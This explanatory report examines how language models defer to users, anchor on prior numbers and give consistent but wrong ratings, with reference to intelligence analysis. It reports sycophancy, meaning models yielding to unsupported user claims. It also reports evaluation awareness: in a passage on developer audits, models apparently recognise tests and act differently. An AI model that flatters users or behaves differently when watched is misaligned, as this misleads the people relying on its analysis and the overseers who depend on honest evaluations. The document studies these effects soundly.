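They tried two anti-sycophancy prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. The gentler one asked the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether the user's claims were correct. The more assertive one told it to treat those claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. Both prompts mentioned only the user. Yet models that followed the user less often under these instructions also followed credible sources less often. The two reductions were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier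 models and 0.90 for two small open models. (The figure for the open models also covers activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs.)

The researchers published more detail on the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often each model switched to a user's view on questions it had answered correctly, and how well it did on ordinary questions that included no user opinion. The last column shows the results after the researchers removed some of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

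| Test | No change | Gentle prompt | Assertive prompt | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: gave way to an opinion or doubt | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Llama: gave way to a claim with a reason | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 55.4% |
| Llama: correct on general-knowledge questions | 62.4% | 37.2% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen: gave way to an opinion or doubt | 51.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% | 29.4% |
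| Qwen: gave way to a claim with a reason | 72.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen: correct on general-knowledge questions | 39.6% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 40.2% |

The gentle prompt worked well on Llama when the user gave only an opinion, but it also made Llama answer far fewer general-knowledge questions correctly. On Qwen, the prompts achieved little and reduced accuracy on those questions by about as much. Neither prompt helped much when the user added a reason, although the reasons had almost no content. One was simply that eliminating the alternatives supported the user's option. A director who writes "an attack is likely, given the pattern of deployments" is giving a similar reason, and these results suggest that a standing instruction to be skeptical would offer little protection. Larger models may respond better to such prompts.

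Removing weights let the researchers test whether deference and useful updating depend on the same parts of the network. They did this in four steps:

1. Collect 512 examples in which the model gave way to an unsupported user.
2. For each weight w, estimate how much less likely those responses would become if w were zero. The estimate is −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is a measure of how improbable the model finds the response, and ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast ℓ changes as w changes.
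3. Protect the weights that matter most for ordinary questions and instructions.
4. Set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero, out of several billion.

The altered models became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, even though none of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source. The researchers measured this in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives a particular answer. In Llama, a reliable source's influence toward the right answer fell by 53 percent, from 6.14 to 2.86, while a user's influence toward a wrong answer fell by only 35 percent. The operation therefore removed proportionally more of the useful influence, which it was supposed to preserve, than of the harmful influence. Qwen did better, losing 25 percent of the useful influence and 42 percent of the harmful influence.

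General damage to the models probably doesn't explain the effect. Their scores on most ordinary tests stayed close to the originals, and removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. The researchers also selected weights using only examples in which models followed reliable sources. About a third of these weights, 30 percent in Qwen and 39 percent in Llama, were also in the set chosen for sycophancy. When the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, the overlap was 70 and 85 percent. A set chosen for recalling facts overlapped by about 1 percent.

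So deference to the user and useful updating share some internal mechanisms, which explains why reducing one tends to reduce the other. The overlap is partial, so developers may find a way to separate them. Both models are small and old by current standards, and running this test on frontier models requires access to their weights.

Removing the weights did not consistently reduce other kinds of flattery, such as excessive praise for a user's work. A model trained to resist the director's factual claims might therefore still overpraise a draft assessment when the director asks for feedback on it.

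### What a rational model would conclude

Multiple-choice questions have correct answers, but most intelligence questions don't when the analyst is working on them. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, therefore compare a model's conclusion with what its own estimates imply. They ask the model how likely an outcome X is, how likely the evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the rational posterior, which is the probability the model ought to state after seeing the evidence:

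P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model gives an attack a 30 percent chance before it sees that field hospitals have received fresh blood. It estimates the chance of such a delivery at 60 percent before an attack and 20 percent during an exercise. The rational posterior is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56 percent. If the model says 65 percent when asked directly, its error is 9 points. (These numbers are invented.)

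Atwell and colleagues asked models for the posterior in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named person predicting X, and with the user predicting X. Comparing the last two is meant to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to learning someone's view. The tasks were forecasting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behavior was acceptable in a given country.

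Every model moved further toward the prediction when it came from the user. The table gives the shifts in log-odds for the models as their developers released them. Assuming natural logarithms, the last column converts the user's extra effect into a probability for a model that would otherwise have given 50 percent.

| Model | Shift from a named person's belief | Further shift when the belief is the user's | 50% would become |
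|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Attributing a belief to the user rather than to someone else had a large extra effect in the smallest models and a slight one in the two commercial models. For GPT-4o mini, most of the shift came from being told that someone held the belief, whoever it was. This fits the finding by Shapira and colleagues that models defer somewhat more to users than to strangers, but that much of this deference is not specific to users. All six models are small or old, though, so the sizes of these shifts are a poor guide to what an agency would see today.

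A shift toward the user can make the answer more rational by accident. In the blood delivery example, suppose the model had underreacted to the evidence and said 45 percent. If the director's belief in an attack then pushed the estimate to 55 percent, its error would fall from 11 points to 1. If the model had started at 65 percent, the same push would have raised the error from 9 points to 19. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Arithmetic guarantees part of it, because raising an estimate that is already too high always increases the error.

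The overall effect on error, a more informative measure, was small and mixed. With the simplest way of asking, the user's belief changed the typical error by −3 to +6 percentage points, and only the two Llama models became significantly worse. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' stated posteriors were 20 to 45 points from the rational ones, depending on the model. In these tests, the models' inability to combine their own estimates was a bigger problem than sycophancy, which supports leaving the multiplication to ordinary software.

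Atwell and colleagues also trained the 1B Llama model to be more consistent. One method, which used examples of the model's own most rational answers, cut the extra effect of the user's belief from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of a named person's belief rose from about zero to 0.66. The model largely stopped favoring the user over other people, but opinions still influenced it.

### Sycophancy in the newest models

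Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Claude Sonnet 4.6 but reports a slight increase in responses that are too discouraging or moralizing. This is compatible with the 78 percent that Shapira and colleagues measured, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still give way often. A director therefore can't infer from such a statement how a model will treat an unsupported opinion.

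The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for deceiving users and for ignoring restrictions, but none for sycophancy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews what is new in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. The review has sections on honesty and self-serving bias, but none on sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues did not test Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the wide gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 makes it risky to guess how the untested models would have done.

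Scores from a developer's own audits have a further weakness, because models increasingly recognize tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of this in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. In those transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. cheema objects that the company does not report how this recognition changes the model's behavior. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 describes the effects so far as modest. Even so, an agency would learn more by testing a model on the agency's own past cases, in the format its analysts use.

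### How a director's belief could enter an ACH matrix

If models respond more to apparent support than to the user's wishes, a director's belief may influence them more when it appears as an expert's view or a tool result than as an opinion. This is an inference from multiple-choice tests, since none of these researchers had models fill in an ACH matrix.

A director's belief could reach the model looking like evidence without anyone intending to mislead. The director might write "I suspect an attack," which fairly labels it as a belief, and an assistant might restate it in the prompt as "our senior regional specialist assesses that an attack is likely." Or the model might search the agency's database, find the director's memo from last month, and treat it as a retrieved document. In both cases the belief is the same, but it now resembles the kinds of evidence that influenced models most in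 the tests.

The brigades example shows how much the label could matter. The original ratings gave odds of 0.5, or a one-in-three chance of an attack. Suppose the director's hunches on such questions are right 60 percent of the time, whether they predict an attack or not. A hunch that an attack is coming then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The same hunch from a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

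| How the model treats the director's belief | Calculation | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the belief | 0.5 | 33% |
| As a hunch that is right 60% of the time | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 43% |
| As a specialist's view that is right 90% of the time | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 82% |

Even 43 percent would be too high if the director had formed the hunch by reading the same five reports. The hunch would then add no new evidence, so its correct ratio would be 1. A model can't detect this overlap unless the prompt explains what the director's belief is based on.

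The effect could be larger or smaller in ACH than in these tests. Shapira and colleagues asked the frontier models for a single letter, and having to explain each mark might help a model detect that the director's belief has no support. But their main tests used questions that the models could already answer. A model's answer is likely to be less certain when the question is whether unchanged leave rosters count against an attack, so the director's belief could affect it more. The belief is also about the hypothesis rather than any one cell, so small effects on individual marks could add up.

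The consistency check in *BASIL* would miss the effect of the director's belief if that belief were in the prompt from the start. When the model in the brigades example rated the reservists and the leave rosters as neutral, the two-thirds probability of an attack followed correctly from its ratings. The measured error would be zero, because the belief had changed the likelihoods and not the calculation. A director can reduce the risk by having the model rate the evidence before adding anyone's conclusion to the prompt.

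## Whether first numbers shift scenario scores

A director's expectation can also reach a model as a number. Last year's risk assessment or a colleague's draft may include a 20 percent chance of a blockade, which the model reads before giving its own estimate. Anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, could then change which scenario ranks first.

### From a likelihood to a ranking

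In an invented example, a model scores a naval blockade and a cyberattack on a port by multiplying each scenario's likelihood by its impact out of 10. The cyberattack has a 70 percent likelihood and an impact of 4, so it scores 2.8. The blockade has an impact of 8, so it needs a 35 percent likelihood to tie.

| Number in the prompt | Model's estimate for the blockade | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
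| 20% | 30% | 2.40 | Second |
| 60% | 46% | 3.68 | First |

The anchoring index measures the pull. It is the difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors:

(46 − 30) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.4

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. If the model's estimate moves 40 percent of the way from its unanchored value toward any anchor, its unanchored estimate here must be about 37 percent. That would give the blockade a score of 2.93 and put it narrowly in first place. An index of just over 0.1 would then be enough for the 20 percent anchor to move the blockade to second place.

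Multiplying likelihood by impact also makes the scores of severe scenarios more sensitive to changes in likelihood. A change of five percentage points moves the score by 0.4 when the impact is 8 and by 0.1 when it is 2. If the same number influences every scenario, it pulls their likelihoods together, so the ranking depends more on impact.

The index comes from research on people. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25 percent, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45 percent. The guesses differed by 20 points and the wheel numbers by 55, so the index is 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

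### Experiments with irrelevant numbers

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, adapted the wheel experiment for six small open models, the largest being Llama-2-7B. The questions asked about other groups of countries in the UN, such as Asian or French-speaking ones, because the models might have read about the original study. Each prompt mentioned a roulette result, and the high and low results were always 55 points apart. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0 to 100 percent, rather than collecting written answers, and then averaged the answers, weighted by probability. This average mostly rose with the higher number, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B ranked as the most sensitive.

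Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave four models 100 factual questions with nine possible answers each. A sentence about a slot machine supplied an irrelevant number, and a control version replaced its digits with X's. The table shows how far the average answer moved from the control, as a share of the range of options. If the low and high numbers are the ends of that range, adding the movements they caused gives a rough anchoring index.

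| Model | Low number | High number | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | 0.09 |

Further training to follow instructions did not make the "Instruct" versions less susceptible. Owusu and colleagues also traced the effect inside the networks and found that low and high numbers acted through nearly the same pathways within a model, but that the instruction training changed which connections mattered most. A fix that works on one version of a model may therefore fail on another.

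These models are small. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 50 factual questions. The anchors were the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, so the high one was 2.25 times the low one. Because the answers ranged from small to very large quantities, Jhang used logarithms:

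index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

When the prompt said that the number came from a random-number generator, the index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. It was 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whose estimates were only about 3 percent higher after the high anchor. It was 0.946 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, whose estimates more than doubled.

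Part of the difference probably comes from what the models already know. Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash after screening for answers they knew. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied whether gpt-oss-120b could know the answer. Its median anchoring index was 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities, where it more or less repeated the anchor. Bose points out that this could be a rational response, because the anchor was the only information available about those commodities.

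People fall in between, with a typical index of about 0.49 even where they have some knowledge. A model's average can therefore be misleading. If the index is 0 on seven questions in ten and 1 on the other three, the average is a reassuring 0.3. Results on general knowledge are a poor guide to how a model will estimate the likelihood of a blockade next year, because the model cannot recall the answer as a fact. The question also differs from one about an invented commodity, because the model has evidence to reason from. Most scenario questions are like this one in that the model has partial knowledge, and Bose did not test such questions.

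### When the first number is an earlier score

In practice, the first number is more likely to be an earlier rating than a roulette result. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

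Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rating fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average rating fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. A 0.71-point drop from an impact rating of 4 would lower a scenario's score by about 18 percent. The effect was weakest when the models reviewed computer code.

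More detailed tests, mainly on GPT-4.1, showed that the presence of a failing score mattered much more than its value. The anchoring index would not detect this effect because it only compares two anchors with each other. A director who tried prior scores of 1 and 3 might get nearly the same rating both times and conclude that prior scores do no harm, even though both scores had lowered the rating.

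The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score, since the same lines also gave the attempt number and said the text was a revision. Nobody told the models that the score was random, and a real failing score would be some evidence that a text was weak. But the texts never changed, so a judge who relied on the text alone would have given the same ratings throughout. An agency that leaves last quarter's scores in the template would create a similar situation.

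Models also differ by developer. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), some prompts gave the number of errors in the passage. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models reported counts close to that number, while two Gemini models still found too few.

The order of the evidence can have a similar effect when no number is involved. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, let ten models search collections of short documents about fictional people and events. They changed only whether the first search result supported the right answer or a wrong one. When it supported a wrong answer, models adopted that answer more often, by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers instead put all the evidence in the prompt, they detected no clear effect of order in nine of the ten models. The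 two tasks differed in other ways, and the searching models could take only three actions before answering. Still, the result supports giving a model the whole file before it scores a scenario, if the file is small enough.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on 100 questions. For 60 of them, they first asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number (whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords, for example) and then asked for a figure. For the other 40, they put an irrelevant number before the question. They asked each question up to 100 times and counted it as anchored if the shift in answers was statistically significant and large.

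| Model | Index, higher-or-lower questions | Anchored, higher-or-lower | Anchored, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 32% | 15% |

The larger models were less susceptible to anchoring, and the two that reason at length before answering had the lowest anchoring indexes, below the human range. The published averages may be somewhat too high because the researchers ignored the sign of the index and counted movement away from an anchor as anchoring.

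Price negotiations give partial support to the idea that reasoning models are less swayed by first numbers. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over 161 products and told the seller to open above its target price. They scored the buyer's result from 0 (the highest acceptable price) to 1 (the buyer's target). The high opening offer lowered the score by about 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.26 for QwQ, a reasoning model built from it. But the score fell by 0.40 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, slightly more than the 0.38 drop for GPT-4o. GPT-4o buyers often reported more satisfaction after paying more, apparently because they had talked the seller down from a higher price.

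In a more recent study, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), reasoning models were no less swayed by a misleading number than comparable models without reasoning, and the effect did not reliably decrease as the models used more reasoning tokens. Kraishan gave seven models management scenarios to answer on a 7- or 11-point scale, with and without the misleading number. The number moved every model's answers toward itself, by an average of 16 percent of the scale, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point one. This is a large effect relative to the variation between models and scenarios (d = 1.89).

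Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than Huang and colleagues' comparison between models that also differ in size and knowledge. But only five of Kraishan's scenarios dealt with anchoring, and the models didn't reason for long. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 reasoning tokens on average, about a paragraph.

Huang and colleagues used many factual questions, whose answers a larger model may recall and a reasoning model may work out, whereas the management scenarios called for judgment, as scenario scoring does. Larger models weren't reliably less influenced by prior scores either. In the tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted much further than Llama-3.1-8B, which barely moved. An agency that pays for a larger model or longer reasoning may get better analysis, but it shouldn't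 assume that this eliminates anchoring.

### Instructions against anchoring

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model not to anchor. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) included such an instruction among the 38 prompts they tested in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. The test used 100 forecasting questions and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

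The anti-anchoring instruction worsened the score by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from no change (adjusted p = 0.997). It also produced the forecasts closest to 50 percent of all 38 prompts, on average 11.9 points away, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. In a scoring exercise, the same shift toward the middle would bring the likelihoods closer together without making them more accurate. But the researchers had not planted any anchors in the questions, so although the instruction didn't improve forecasts in general, it might still protect a model from a misleading number.

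Other studies deliberately gave models anchors. The earliest of them, Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o with estimates attributed to experts. Telling the models to ignore the estimates, reason step by step or reflect on their answers didn't reliably reduce the anchoring.

| Prompt | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard the prior score, or reason step by step | Kapetanovic and colleagues | Neither reduced the drop in ratings |
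| Think carefully before answering | Huang and colleagues | Anchored questions rose from 35% to 37% (Llama-3.1-8B) and from 40% to 43% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Set a standard for the answer first, then answer | Huang and colleagues | Fell from 35% to 25% (Llama); no improvement (Qwen) |
| Repeat every number in the prompt first | Kraishan | Anchoring fell by about a tenth (p = 0.057) |
| Warn the buyer about the seller's tactic | Takenami and colleagues | Smaller loss in four ordinary models; no loss in QwQ |
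| Give five weighted estimates | Jhang | Index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 (Qwen3-8B) but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Show a high and a low hint together | Lou and Sun | On one question, GPT-4 averaged 10.07, against 10.00 with no hint |

General advice to be careful did little. The more successful prompts mostly gave the model something specific to do or know, but even these worked unevenly. Asking for five estimates made one model noticeably worse, though it had hardly anchored before. A prompt that helps one model therefore needs to be tested again before an agency uses it on another. Showing a high and a low figure also has a weakness, since the model's answer may settle between them, in which case whoever chose the figures has largely determined the answer.

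### When the director's number deserves weight

Shifting toward a first number is an error if the number came from a slot machine, but a director's 20 percent may summarize years of experience or a source that the model hasn't seen, and the model would then be wrong to ignore it. How much weight it deserves depends on how accurate such estimates have been. Suppose the director's likelihoods typically miss by 10 points and the model's by 20, and their errors are unrelated. The best average weights each estimate in proportion to one over the square of its typical error, which gives the director 80 percent of the weight. If the errors were reversed, the director would get 20 percent. An index of 0.4 is therefore too high for a random number or the less accurate director, and too low for the more accurate one. If the director and the model had worked from the same reports, their errors would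 overlap, and combining their estimates would improve accuracy less.

Forecasting research shows that a good first number can be very useful. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that can start from the current price on a prediction market, which was the most useful single input on questions that had one. On other questions, the system can start from a historical rate. For questions from ACLED, a database of political violence, that rate was 23 percent for any increase and close to zero for a tenfold spike. A director who supplies such a rate gives the model evidence about how likely the outcome is.

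Even a good starting number can be improved by giving it only part of the weight. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the best combination on heavily traded markets gave about a third of its weight to the model's forecasts and beat both the model and the market alone. On another set of questions, adding the market price didn't improve the model's forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models, left to themselves, stayed close to the market price when they could see market data, although they avoided the extreme probabilities that markets give to near-certain events.

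In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), forecasts were better calibrated when the model treated the market's figure as a baseline to evaluate. The questions were about which words executives would use on calls with investors, so the result may not carry over to wars and coups. Still, it suggests that telling the model where a number came from and asking whether the evidence supports it is better than telling it to ignore the number.

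A director's estimate, unlike a market price, has no public track record, so readers need to see it separately. As with ratings of evidence, the model can score the scenarios first, without the director's figures. The director's estimates can then go in a second column, with a stated weight for combining them with the model's scores.

### Geopolitical scenarios and human scorers

Researchers don't appear to have published the most relevant experiment, which would plant different numbers in a set of geopolitical scenarios and compare the rankings that models and analysts produce. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) is closest in subject. It collected probabilities from several models during an unfolding international crisis but didn't vary any starting figure. The models' scores for agreement with what happened ranged from 0.63 to 0.75. They did best on economic consequences, with an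 average of 0.79, and were less reliable at interpreting ambiguous strategic intentions. If a first number influences models most when they have the least information, it probably has the most effect on scenarios that depend on an adversary's intentions.

Human scorers anchor too, so a model with an anchoring index of 0.3 could still anchor less than the people it replaces. But the human range of 0.4 to 0.6 comes mainly from ordinary participants answering general questions, and trained analysts scoring scenarios may anchor more or less than that.

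Analysts may also anchor on the model's estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites an experiment in which family doctors estimated a patient's cancer risk, saw an AI system's estimate and then revised their own. On average they moved 54 percent of the way toward the system's figure. A director's number could therefore affect an analyst who never saw it. If it moved a model's estimate 40 percent of the way toward it, and an analyst with an independent view then gave the model's estimate the same weight as those doctors did, the analyst's estimate would shift by about a fifth of the gap between the director's number and the model's original estimate (0.4 × 0.54 ≈ 0.22).

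## Whether consistent ratings are accurate ratings

An analyst who doubts a model's score can run the prompt again. Even if ten runs all put the chance of a blockade near 30 percent, they may all have made the same mistake. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same item the same score, while validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to. Two reviewers who graded intelligence reports by length would agree almost perfectly, but their grades would be a poor measure of the reasoning.

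Reliability still matters because it limits validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A tradecraft grade with a reliability of 0.36 could therefore have a correlation of at most 0.6 with the report's accuracy.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers often measure inter-rater reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). Suppose that several reviewers score the same set of reports. The scores will differ because some reports are better, because some reviewers are stricter, and because reviewers react differently to particular reports. The ICC is the share of the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that comes from differences between the reports. With invented variances of 40 for the reports, 15 for strictness and 45 for the remaining disagreement, it is:

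40 ÷ (40 + 15 + 45) = 0.40

If three reviewers grade each report and the agency averages their scores, the 60 units of disagreement shrink to 20, and the reliability of the average is 40 ÷ (40 + 20), or 0.67. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer from the reliability of a single rater, r, and the number of raters, k:

reliability of the average = (k × r) ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r] = (3 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.67

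Six such raters would reach 0.80. The formula assumes that raters' disagreements are independent, so one rater's harshness tends to offset another's generosity.

The ICC also depends on how much the reports vary in quality. If that variance were 10 instead of 40, the same reviewers would have an ICC of 10 ÷ 70, or 0.14. This might happen at an agency whose analysts all draft with the same model, because the drafts could become too alike for reviewers to rank reliably.

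### Fifteen raters and the ICD 203 standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has turned the nine standards of ICD 203 into a rating scale, which mostly describes poor, fair, good and excellent work on each. Researchers in Melbourne, with funding from IARPA, tested whether people who use this scale agree with one another. They had 15 humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays grade 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. The raters trained together for two hours, then worked under supervision for four days without discussing the reports. The researchers left out the standard on explaining changes from earlier judgments, because the invented problems had none.

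A single rater's reliability was 0.37, which researchers conventionally call poor. Averaging helped about as much as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

| Raters averaged | Predicted from a single rater | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The reliability of three raters just reached the range conventionally called good, which starts at 0.60, and the researchers recommended using at least three for quality control. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.80. When the researchers dropped the standard on visual information, the reliability of three raters rose to 0.76, almost the same as for six raters using the full scale.

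The raters were new to the scale, and experienced reviewers might agree more. But the reports were short and self-contained, and real ones are harder to judge.

The experiment also gives reasons to doubt the scale's validity. On the standard for accurate judgments, raters mark only whether a report's judgments are unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, and unconditioned judgments get the top mark. A report that flatly predicted an attack that never happened could therefore earn full marks on that standard. Some raters complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking, such as separating information under headings, even when this was done badly. One described a report that scored very well without addressing the question. Fifteen raters could agree almost perfectly on such a report's score, but this would show only that they had applied the scale in the same way.

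### Ten runs of one model

Running a model ten times resembles asking ten reviewers, and it costs much less. But the runs share the same network, the same training and usually the same prompt. Suppose that a model's estimates are too high by b points on average, and that each run adds a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. The average of n runs is then off by b plus the average of the n random errors. Squaring this and taking the expected value removes the cross term, because the random errors average zero. What remains is:

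mean squared error = b² + s² ÷ n

With a bias of 10 points and a standard deviation of 12, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) falls quickly at first and then hardly at all:

| Runs | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 + 144 = 244 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 100 + 48 = 148 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 100 + 14.4 = 114.4 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 100 + 1.4 = 101.4 | 10.1 |

No number of runs brings the error below 10. An analyst can't see this from the runs alone, because their scatter shows the standard deviation but not the bias. A bias can even raise an ICC calculated across runs. If a model consistently gives higher scores to reports that agree with the director, the ICC counts the extra points as a real difference between the reports.

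Human raters are biased too, but their biases are partly their own. One reviewer distrusts satellite evidence and another is impressed by long source lists, so averaging their scores reduces both effects. This is one reason why averaging a few analysts' probabilities worked so well in the tribe experiment. The same reasoning applies to a panel of different models. If m models each run n times, the error has three parts:

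mean squared error = shared bias² + variance of individual biases ÷ m + s² ÷ (m × n)

Suppose the 10-point bias combines a 6-point bias that all the models share with a typical individual bias of 8 points (36 + 64 = 100).

| Panel | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One model, ten runs | 36 + 64 + 14.4 = 114.4 | 10.7 |
| Three models, one run each | 36 + 21.3 + 48 = 105.3 | 10.3 |
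| Three models, ten runs each | 36 + 21.3 + 4.8 = 62.1 | 7.9 |
| Ten models, one run each | 36 + 6.4 + 14.4 = 56.8 | 7.5 |

In this example, three runs from three models are slightly better than ten runs from one. A larger panel does not reduce the shared 6 points. If every model reads the same prompt, the effect of the director's framing is part of those 6 points. The same would be true of three human analysts who all started from the same loaded question.

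Repeating runs is still worthwhile when the random error is large. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, found that combining three to five runs made results on finance and accounting tasks much more consistent. With newer models, combining runs may also have made sentiment classification more accurate. They also considered "G-hacking", in which someone runs a model several times and reports only the result they like, and judged the risk fairly low for their tasks. G-hacking might be easier for a director who wants a particular ranking of two close scenarios, since one favorable run would be enough.

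### What unanimous answers were worth

A test with business research shows that a model can be consistent and wrong. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They gave it the same prompt ten times per hypothesis and compared its answers with the articles' findings. They used GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. Both are well behind today's best models, and Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes them as free and commonly available.

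| Result over ten runs | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Right four to nine times | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| Right three times or fewer | 20.4% | 17.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Cicek and colleagues emphasize the inconsistency, since more than a quarter of the hypotheses in 2025 got at least one wrong answer. The last row is more worrying for someone deciding whether to trust repeated runs. GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8 percent of the hypotheses, and about 16 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong (13.9 ÷ 86.8). An analyst who accepted only unanimous answers would have been right about 84 percent of the time, barely better than 80 percent for a single run. A majority vote could have reached 82.1 percent at most, because the model was right in three runs or fewer on the other 17.9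 percent of the hypotheses.

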